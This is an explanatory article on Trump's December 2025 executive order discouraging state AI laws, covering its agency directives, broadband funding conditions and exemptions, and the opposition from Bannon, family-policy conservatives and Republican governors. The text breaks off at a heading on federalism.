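# Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws and the opposition to it on the populist right

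## What led to the order, and what does it tell the government to do?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025 to discourage US states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold certain federal money from states that keep them. AI companies led by OpenAI and Google had lobbied for such a measure for months, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Democrats and civil-liberties groups opposed it, as did part of Trump's own coalition: his former adviser Steve Bannon, conservatives who campaign on children and family life, and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

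An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies that answer to him, and it cannot make or repeal a law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president generally cannot do so by executive order. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, points out that Trump's order does not purport to preempt state laws, although some headlines suggested it did. State AI laws stayed in force after the signing. The order changed only what federal lawyers, grant officers and regulators were supposed to do about them.

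States passed their own AI laws because Congress had set no federal standard. Employers were already using AI to assess job applications, insurers to handle medical claims and police to identify suspects. Two state laws figure most in the dispute. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to assess them every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats protected groups. When Trump signed the order in December 2025, the Colorado act was due to take effect the following June. Colorado replaced it before then, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With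 New Framework* recounts, with a narrower law enacted in May 2026.

### Two defeats in Congress

Republicans in Congress had first tried to block state AI laws through legislation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget from this kind of bill, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. States would have to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for additional funds from the federal broadband programme, BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment).

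That version satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian but met wide opposition. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, listed 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among its opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about losing state laws on children's safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during a 27-hour voting session, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

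Trump had made no direct public statement during that fight, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. On November 18 he called on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and promised that it could protect children and prevent censorship, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). The next day the White House circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", a blunter title than the final one, as Justin Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*.

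The draft leaked while Republican leaders were still trying to get preemption through Congress, this time by adding it to the must-pass annual defence bill. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, and David Sacks led the effort, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, usually called the "AI czar" in the press. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, and the final text left it out. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on AI policy in Congress.

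The order was the fallback, and by December 8 Trump had announced that it was coming. Sacks was already defending it against the charge that it amounted to an amnesty for AI companies. In a post reported in Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025), he called the dispute "a question of jurisdiction", meaning which level of government should write the rules. That description would fit a federal statute with its own AI rules, but it fits the order less well, because in December 2025 there was no federal rulebook to replace the state ones.

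### The administration's case

Trump gave three reasons for the order in its opening section (Federal Register, 2025). He said state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 regimes and makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also said that states increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce by reaching beyond the state's borders.

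The order gives an example only for its complaint about bias, citing the Colorado AI Act, the one state law it singles out. Trump said the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Bullock thinks the act is a bad law but disputes that reading. Sacks gave the scale of the patchwork at the signing, claiming that legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills before them and had passed over 100, with a quarter of the bills in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, calls the figure of 1,000 much repeated but disputed. Even if that figure is accurate, most of the bills it counts are proposals that no company has to comply with.

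All three reasons rest on an argument about China. The order's backers argue that American companies are in a race only one country can win, and that state rules cost them time and money their foreign competitors don't have to spend. On this view, a restrictive law in California or Colorado is a national-security problem. The order refers only to "adversaries", but its backers named China. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the signing. Trump said that the winner would probably be the United States or China and that "right now, we're winning by a lot." *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued the same day, warned that without a single standard China "will easily catch us".

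Cruz compared the order with the light-touch approach to the internet that President Bill Clinton adopted by executive order. He credited that approach, in contrast to Europe's heavier regulation, with faster American growth over the following 30 years. Broadband Breakfast reported the remarks in *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025).

Trump's explanation in the Oval Office was simpler and less accurate. He said companies need a central source of approval and could never obtain 50 approvals from 50 states. But neither SB 53 nor the Colorado AI Act required developers to get a state's permission to release a model, and the order doesn't set up a federal approval process. The burden was paperwork, disclosure and legal liability, which may be heavy for a small firm.

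### What each agency must do

Sections 3 to 8 contain the order's instructions to the government. The 30-day and 90-day deadlines, counted from the day of signing, fell on January 10 and March 11, 2026.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
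| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the federal telecommunications agency NTIA | Issue a notice barring states with those laws from leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies that make discretionary grants | Determine whether they can attach similar conditions to those grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
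| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require "deceptive" AI outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, with the president's science adviser | Draft a preemption proposal for Congress | None |

Most of this depends on the Commerce Department's list. The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The department may also name state laws it approves of.

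The other steps depend on the list to different degrees. The Task Force can sue without waiting for Commerce, because it may challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the administration's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation, whether or not the law is on the list. The broadband ban must wait, because it applies only to states whose laws Commerce has identified. The order makes the list and the broadband notice due on the same day, which left no time to write one in light of the other. The FCC's deadline also depends on when the list is published. Had Commerce published it on the last permitted day, the FCC would have had until June 9, 2026.

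Trump suggested two grounds for those lawsuits: that existing federal regulations already preempt a state law, or that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. He left any other grounds to the Attorney General's judgment. The commerce argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have drawn from the Constitution that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Bullock traces the argument's use against AI laws to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which set it out in September 2025, and doubts that it would succeed against the laws most often discussed.

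Congress created the BEAD broadband programme in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it, and fixed each state's share by a formula. States planned to spend much of the money on building networks and some on other things, such as digital-literacy classes and devices. In June 2025 the administration rewrote the programme. NTIA dropped a preference for fibre-optic cable, let in satellite and fixed wireless providers, made the states choose their contractors again and withdrew its approval for spending on anything other than networks. Brian McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, estimates that these changes freed over $21 billion, about half the programme. These are the "non-deployment funds" that a state loses under section 5(a) if Commerce lists one of its AI laws.

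NTIA must explain in its notice how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that run on them. The ban applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and how far that is remains contested. In one respect, the order goes further than the moratorium the Senate rejected. Under the final drafts of that measure, Bullock notes, a state risked its broadband money only if it chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding, a choice the order does not give states.

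Section 5(b) could affect even more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, by Bullock's account, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary grants. Agencies must determine whether they can lawfully make these grants conditional on a state not passing any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. A state that already has such a law could keep it and still receive the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

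The two regulators have vaguer tasks. The FCC only has to open a proceeding "to determine whether" to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and it could decide against adopting one. The order cites no statute that gives the FCC power over AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests the agency might use a provision of the Communications Act that bars state rules prohibiting telecommunications services, because the FCC's chairman had raised the idea earlier in the year.

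The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, must issue a policy statement arguing that federal law preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The theory is that these state laws force developers to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, but a company or the Justice Department could cite it in court.

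Section 8 calls for a legislative proposal to create the national standard that Trump said he wanted. Only Congress could enact it, and Bullock thought Congress was unlikely to do so.

Sacks's office has a role in all six sections. The special adviser co-writes the proposal to Congress, and the Justice Department, Commerce, the FCC, the FTC and the grant-making agencies must consult him. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, argued in NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess* that this gave Sacks extraordinary power to decide which laws the government attacks. Formally, the Attorney General decides whom to sue and the Secretary of Commerce decides which laws go on the list. But Sacks had championed the order, and he can shape most of these decisions because officials must consult him on each one.

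### How the signed text differs from the leaked draft

Bullock found the two versions virtually identical in substance. Both include the litigation unit, the list, the broadband ban and the tasks for the two regulators, with the same deadlines. Most of the important changes are in tone and in section 8.

The draft had attacked California by name. It called SB 53 burdensome, dismissed the catastrophic risks the law addresses as speculative, and blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", implying that some in the field stoke fear to get rules that suit them. The final order dropped all of this and kept only the criticism of Colorado. Bullock concluded that the odds of the administration targeting SB 53 had fallen from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Even that may overstate the effect of the edit, because the White House put California back in its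 fact sheet, which accused both states of considering rules to make AI companies censor outputs and insert "left-wing ideology". The fact sheet also restored the count of 1,000 bills that had been cut from the order.

Some additions softened the text. The signed version includes a passage on working with Congress towards a framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities. The Task Force's mandate covered state AI laws in general in the draft, but in the signed version it covers those inconsistent with the order's policy. However, agencies reviewing their grants must now consult the special adviser, which Bullock thought might make them somewhat more willing to withhold money.

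The White House had held the order back after the leak while members of Congress, including Republicans, objected to it. The edits seem intended to address those objections while changing little about how the order works.

### What the exemptions cover

The largest addition is section 8(b), which lists the kinds of otherwise lawful state laws that the proposal to Congress must not try to preempt: child-safety protections, rules on data centres and computing infrastructure (though the proposal may still include general permitting reforms), and rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The list also allows for "other topics as shall be determined".

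These exemptions apply only to the proposal. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no similar ones. As the order is written, Commerce could list a state's child-safety law as onerous, the Task Force could sue over it, and the state could lose its broadband money. The same could happen with a law on data centres or state procurement.

Sacks described the order differently at the signing, saying that the administration would not push back on every state law and citing one example: "kids safety, we're going to protect". In the NEPC piece, Mock, who had spoken to governors' offices that week, accused him of spreading misinformation about this, particularly to Republican governors. A milder reading is that Sacks was announcing how the administration meant to use its discretion under the order, though the order also allows it to change its mind.

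In *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher and harsh critic of the order, accepts that section 8(b) formally limits only the proposal, but expects officials to treat it as guidance for everything else. Dozens of states have outlawed AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Those laws mostly punish the people who make and share the images, and they cost AI developers little. Pfefferkorn argues that suing to overturn them would be politically disastrous. The government also has too few lawyers to sue over everything, so she expects officials to welcome a list of subjects they can leave alone.

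This is convincing for laws against abuse images, but less so for laws on chatbots, which directly affect what developers build. Pfefferkorn herself points out that a state bill barring chatbots from giving minors accurate information about suicide methods would technically require a model to alter its truthful outputs, which is what Commerce and the FTC are supposed to look for. She still predicts that the administration would let it pass. Bullock is more doubtful. He argues that "child safety" is a broad and poorly defined category, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it, so sparing them all might prove unworkable or unattractive.

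A state that relied on Sacks's assurance would have had no remedy if the administration broke it. Under section 9, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government, so a state could not have sued to enforce an exemption even if the litigation section had included one. Sacks left the special adviser's post in March 2026 after using up the 130 days he was allowed to serve in it, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026).

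## Why did Bannon and other populists oppose the order?

Sacks's assurances did not satisfy the populist right, the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large technology companies. Its leading figures objected that the order would remove state rules on AI with no federal rules to replace them, and that the AI industry had obtained the order from the White House through Sacks. Most of them worried about AI's effects on children and jobs, while fewer worried that advanced AI might escape human control.

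Bannon, the chief strategist in Trump's first White House, made the case most loudly, on his "War Room" podcast. Joe Allen, the podcast's AI specialist, wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism (the ambition to remake humans through technology). Think-tank staff made similar arguments in calmer language, among them Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Wes Hodges and Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation.

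### The attempt to change the order

In the week of the signing, populists pitched two alternative drafts of the order to the White House, which had asked several Republican governors what sort of order Trump could sign. People familiar with the effort called it a "family intervention", according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order*. AI and family-policy groups on the right had some input into both drafts, but Axios' sources did not name the groups.

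One draft would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy and defined it as national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and human well-being. It would have created a Federal-State AI Working Group, with the White House science office and the National Governors Association among its chairs. States would have helped shape federal policy instead of defending their laws against it in court.

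The other draft still targeted state laws, but only "woke" ones, meaning laws that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. It would probably have covered the Colorado AI Act but not SB 53. Hodges called the flourishing draft "a legitimate effort" and thought this one was suitably targeted. He said it was "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples".

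Allen praised both drafts on "War Room" on Wednesday. He warned that if Republicans handed the future to people like Elon Musk and Sam Altman, "they're gonna get wrecked". Trump signed the order the next day, and Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) confirmed that it included neither proposal. The signed text includes no working group and lets the Justice Department sue over far more than "woke" laws.

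Republicans in Congress were much quieter than Bannon. By the afternoon after the signing, none of the members who had warned about AI had condemned the order, according to Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson and Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Chip Roy and Thomas Massie had not commented. Only Marsha Blackburn had, and she supported the order: "President Trump is right: we need federal standards".

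Press accounts have sometimes failed to distinguish opposition to the order from opposition to other attempts to block state AI laws. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, listed Hawley among the conservatives who objected to the order but quoted nothing he had said about it. Hawley's clearest statement dates from October, before the draft leaked, when he told reporters it was "a terrible idea" to stop states protecting their own children. Raw Story's coverage of the order quoted Greene as vowing, "If you kill federalism, I'm out," but her post was about a bill that would have let AI "run wild for the next 10 years".

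Some House Republicans defended state laws in the days after the signing, without attacking Trump. Byron Donalds of Florida told NOTUS that he opposed a blanket federal moratorium because states were "uniquely positioned" to deal with privacy and safety. Clay Higgins called the states a suitable "petri dish" for AI policy. Mike Lawler of New York wanted a federal framework but wasn't "adamantly opposed to states having a say".

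### An "amnesty" for AI companies

Bannon called the preemption measures that had failed in Congress "AI Amnesty", and critics applied the name to the order too. They argued that removing state laws before a federal law replaced them would leave companies under no rules, rather than the single set a federal law would provide. *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), an essay in the conservative online magazine American Thinker, argued that Republican leaders should not preempt state AI laws "until a federal standard is in place".

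Blackburn had made the same argument in the Senate that summer. She wanted preemption as long as it came with protections for children and artists, which explains why she helped defeat the moratorium in July but praised the order in December. She took the order's call for a federal framework as an invitation to write those protections. She then proposed the "Trump America AI Act", a single federal rulebook that she said the president had asked her to introduce.

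Sacks answered that the order was not "an amnesty or moratorium" but a set of tools against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws. He was right about its legal form, since state laws stayed in force. AI companies also remained subject to ordinary law, under which several families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over their teenagers' suicides. "Amnesty" is therefore too strong a word for the order as a whole. It comes closest to describing the section on discretionary grants, which provides for binding agreements not to enforce a state's AI law.

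Bannon weakened the charge by calling the order "entirely unenforceable", because an order with no force cannot excuse anyone. Both complaints can hold only if states drop their laws for fear of being sued or losing funds. But on the eve of the signing, Bannon predicted a "legal morass" in which states would "unleash a million lawsuits", the Washington Examiner (2025) reported.

### Sacks, the industry and the president

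Bannon blamed the order on Sacks and the investors around him. In January 2026 he told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive to the tech 'Broligarchs'". The Washington Examiner's *Trump pushes through on national AI order despite GOP resistance* quotes his earlier remark to the New York Times that tech leaders were taking the White House "down the road to perdition".

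There is good evidence that the industry shaped the policy. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google had lobbied for it, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI policy under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The White House had given him ethics waivers so that he could work on AI policy despite these holdings. The government-ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called the waivers a "sham". Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of other holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

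Bannon called Sacks's judgment a "bigger problem" than those conflicts of interest, accusing him of caring about the industry's dominance and ignoring public safety. This is a sounder objection, because someone with no investments could hold Sacks's views about start-ups and China. Bannon also feared that Sacks and his allies would seek a taxpayer bailout if the AI investment boom collapsed, as Sacks had for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Sacks had written in November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

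There is weaker evidence for the claim that Sacks deceived Trump. On the day of the signing, Bannon texted that Sacks "completely misleads the President on preemption", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*. But Trump had publicly asked for a single federal standard in November and again that week. The White House had also shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, so Sacks did not rush an unprepared president into signing the order. Trump's remark about needing 50 approvals from 50 states suggests that he misunderstood the state laws, but it doesn't show that a better briefing would have changed his mind.

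Blaming Sacks let Trump's allies fight his policy without breaking with him. According to Raw Story's summary of a report in The Hill, Alexander Bolton observed that Republican critics were "holding back from criticizing the president directly". Bannon described the order as something "tech bros" were doing to Trump, turning his base against him "while they line their pockets". American Thinker likewise faulted Republican leaders in Congress and credited Trump with "openness to the normal legislative process", which the order then bypassed.

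Others were a little bolder. Toscano told NOTUS it would look bad "to have the president handcuffing states" on behalf of San Francisco Bay Area companies. Jipping and Malcolm (2025) criticized the order mostly in their title, *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, and wrote that they hoped Trump's approach would respect federalism.

### Children, jobs and creative work

Conservatives who spoke of AI safety usually meant child safety. Hawley wanted states to be free to act against sexual exploitation and deepfake pornography. Allen wanted them to shield vulnerable people from chatbots that lure "kids into suicide" or draw users into psychosis. Blackburn also wanted protection for musicians and other artists, whose work and likenesses AI can copy.

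Toscano argued that technology companies treat AI as fragile and in need of protection from regulators, when the fragile things are family life and children's well-being. He proposed a federal working group on technology and the family, and a council to connect Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, with religious Americans. Cochrane traced the dispute to beliefs about human nature. He told Mitchell that someone who thinks people are "completely material and ultimately programmable" will have a different idea of flourishing from someone who believes in the soul.

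The order's defenders and its populist critics disagreed over whether to trust Sacks's promise to leave state child safety laws alone, not over whether child safety mattered.

The disagreement was deeper on jobs. Bannon argued that AI was already keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technical work, and that this was reducing Trump's support among the young. Mitchell cited polling in which Trump's approval among Gen Z voters had fallen by 42 points in a year, but that figure doesn't show how much AI contributed to the drop. Allen, who was more cautious, thought AI could not yet replace American workers on a large scale but might if it kept improving.

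It is less clear how defending the existing state laws would have saved those jobs, since neither SB 53 nor the Colorado AI Act stops a company from replacing its staff with AI. Allen answered that states could "throw sand in the gears" and should be used "to impede these companies' advancement". He agreed with the order's backers that state laws slow AI companies down, but he thought this was a good reason to keep the laws.

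### The argument from catastrophic risk

Bannon and Allen went further than the family groups. On his podcast in November 2025 Bannon called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". He wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until people understood the risks better. Applied to the order, the argument has five steps:

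1. The most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because their developers lose control of them.
2. Companies competing with one another will not take enough care unless the law makes them.
3. No federal law makes them.
4. A few state laws, chiefly SB 53, require at least some care.
5. If those laws go before Congress has passed one of its own, developers of frontier models will have no binding safety rules to follow.

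On the third point, Bannon told NPR that there were "ten times more regulations" on opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill than on AI. The number is rhetorical, but he was right that the federal government had no binding rules for frontier models. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of powerful systems to share safety-test data with the government, but Trump repealed it on the first day of his second term, as the Daily Herald recounted. The main AI-related measure Congress had passed in 2025, the Take It Down Act, deals with sexual images shared without consent.

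The administration disputed the first two steps of the argument. In the leaked draft order, which Transformer published in full, the White House dismissed the danger behind SB 53 as a "purely speculative suspicion" and blamed such laws on fear-based regulatory capture. Sacks likewise attributed public alarm about AI to a campaign with wealthy donors. A writer in Fortune (2025) who takes the risk seriously replied that when rich people agree a danger is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". He added that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job losses, not extinction.

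"Speculative" is fair in one sense, since the catastrophe SB 53 is meant to prevent had not happened, but the incident reports the law requires would help show whether the suspicion is justified. The administration's position had also moved by May 2026, when Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national-security risks before their release, which ARI put to voters in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

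OpenAI and Google, two of the largest developers, were lobbying to be rid of state rules, which also weakens the capture charge. If those rules protected big companies, these two would have had reason to keep them.

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in November, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." That is a reasonable worry about a law as broad as Colorado's, but it hardly applies to SB 53, because very few start-ups develop frontier models.

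Populists agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China but disagreed with the administration about how. Hawley thought the priority should be keeping American chips and investment out of Chinese hands, and Bannon accused the "Broligarchs" of trying to sell China everything it needed. If the administration was willing to let Nvidia sell chips to China, populists had some reason to doubt that a California disclosure law was the larger threat to the American lead.

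Almost everyone accepted that no federal standard existed, and Sacks, Blackburn and American Thinker all said they wanted one. They disagreed about whether state laws should survive until Congress acted, which depends on how likely one considers a catastrophe and how burdensome one considers the laws. Saving SB 53 would have achieved only a small part of what Bannon wanted, because it doesn't require a pause or let California block a dangerous model.

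### What Republican voters told pollsters

Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the factions opposed to the "tech accelerationist crowd" make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. That figure is plausible as a measure of support for AI regulation in general. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, 82 percent of Republicans wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models. In a May 2026 Morning Consult poll of 750 Republican voters for ARI, a group that favours AI safeguards, 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems.

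Support for state laws was much weaker and depended on the question. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, commissioned its November 2025 *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* from YouGov. The table shows its result alongside those from Demand Progress and Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
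|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Trump voters, in a sample of 1,000 voters | Should Congress add a provision to a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI? | 43% oppose, 25% support, 32% unsure |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Republicans, in a sample of 2,257 likely voters | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 47% yes, 41% no |
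| Demand Progress, same poll | Republicans, among 1,529 of those voters | One national standard with no state additions, or a federal minimum that states may exceed? | 46% one standard, 38% federal minimum |
| Politico, May 2026 | People who voted for Trump in 2024 | Should the federal government or the states set the rules? | 59% federal government, 24% states |

Republicans leaned towards keeping state laws unless pollsters proposed a federal standard to replace them. This fits the "amnesty" argument better than it fits a general attachment to state regulation. The preferences were also weakly held. When Demand Progress specified that the federal standard would include transparency rules for major AI companies, Republicans favoured letting states add their own laws by 44 to 40 percent. When it described preemption in the defence bill as a dispute between the two parties, they sided with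 their own party by 44 to 32 percent.

An industry poll with different wording got a very different result. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology trade group, asked 1,978 registered voters of all parties to choose between one national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Respondents had no "unsure" option, and 71 percent chose the national policy. None of these questions was about the executive order.

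Republican strategists saw a danger for the 2026 midterms. In a December memo to congressional leaders that NOTUS obtained, Chapin Fay warned against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry". But Donalds doubted that voters would turn against Republicans over state AI laws.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report an experiment within a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, then asked respondents whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Republican candidates who supported federal preemption lost support among voters of both parties in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but not in the other states. The result suggests that supporting preemption was riskiest for Republicans in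 the party's strongest states, though Toscano and Stone acknowledge that what people tell a pollster about changing their vote is weak evidence of what they will do.

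## Why did Republican state officials object, and does the law support them?

Republican governors and legislators objected mainly because the order threatened laws they had passed or were about to propose. They also argued, correctly, that only Congress can override a state's laws. They would have a much weaker legal case against Congress, which could override most of these laws if it had the votes.

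### What the state Republicans wanted

Ron DeSantis announced an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida a week before the signing. It would have given parents more control, limited deepfakes, and set rules for chatbots, insurers and data centres. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, quoted him that day saying a congressional block on state laws would "take away the rights of states" to protect people. After Trump said an executive order was coming, DeSantis wrote that such an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action".

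Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that after the signing he doubted Florida would do anything to provoke a federal lawsuit, and expected to win any such suit under the Tenth Amendment. That amendment reserves to the states and the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, backed the "human flourishing" draft that populists had proposed to the White House. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* noted that his state already required companies to disclose their use of AI in fields such as finance and mental health. Cox distinguishes between building a model and selling it. He sees a case for leaving developers alone while they compete with China, but he said in Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) that the state will step in "once you start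 selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". This distinction would protect Utah's chatbot rules better than it would protect SB 53, which regulates developers.

Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had been among the sharpest critics of preemption. In June 2025 she led 16 other Republican governors in a letter that called the moratorium "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned", according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. She had signed three AI laws that year. Her tone had changed by December, when her spokesperson told Axios that she "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and wanted to work with him to protect Americans. The statement did not defend state laws or endorse the order.

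Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, planned to keep legislating. She said in TIME's *How Trump’s Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party* that Texas couldn't be "handcuffed by the federal government". She welcomed the order's exemption for child safety, although it covers only the proposal to Congress. She also worried that federal officials would attack state laws simply because they disliked them.

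Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina representative, lost his 17-year-old son to suicide in 2022 after an online predator targeted the boy in a scam. Guffey planned a bill on chatbots, and complained in *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (Fitzgerald, 2025) that the law treats AI as a service. If it were a product, he argued, consumer law would let the authorities recall it and make the company fix it. Before Trump signed the order, Guffey had promised to respond to any such order by passing "as many regulations as I can on AI just to get challenged in court", according to *Legislators should exert states' rights and regulate AI* (Knapp, 2025).

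Guffey and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, also led a letter in November 2025 urging Congress to keep preemption out of the defence bill. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, counts 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent among the signers, making 37 percent of them Republican. In the same week, 36 attorneys general sent Congress a similar letter. The National Association of Attorneys General lists them by jurisdiction in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. At least ten were Republicans, from Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. The attorneys general of Florida, Texas and Arkansas did not sign.

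Both letters came before the order and concerned Congress, so they are weaker evidence of how many Republicans would oppose Trump directly. But in March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump himself that state AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

### Would they accept preemption from Congress?

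Most of the Republican state officials who objected would accept federal preemption if Congress enacted it, on conditions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the order an "overreaching act" but told KSL that he supported a single national framework if Congress wrote it. Paxton wanted Texas to keep its own policies until Congress passed "meaningful federal legislation". DeSantis conceded that Congress could "theoretically" preempt the states, but called its 2025 attempt an "AI amnesty" because it offered no rules to replace the states' own. He made the same complaint about a new White House effort in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

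Guffey came closest to rejecting preemption altogether, saying the federal government had no right to stop him from protecting his constituents. But he had earlier said in Charleston City Paper's *S.C. charts early course on artificial intelligence* (2025) that states should not have the right to stifle a specific industry. His statements are compatible with a federal law that limits what states can demand of AI developers, as long as it lets states protect children.

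### The federalism argument and its critics

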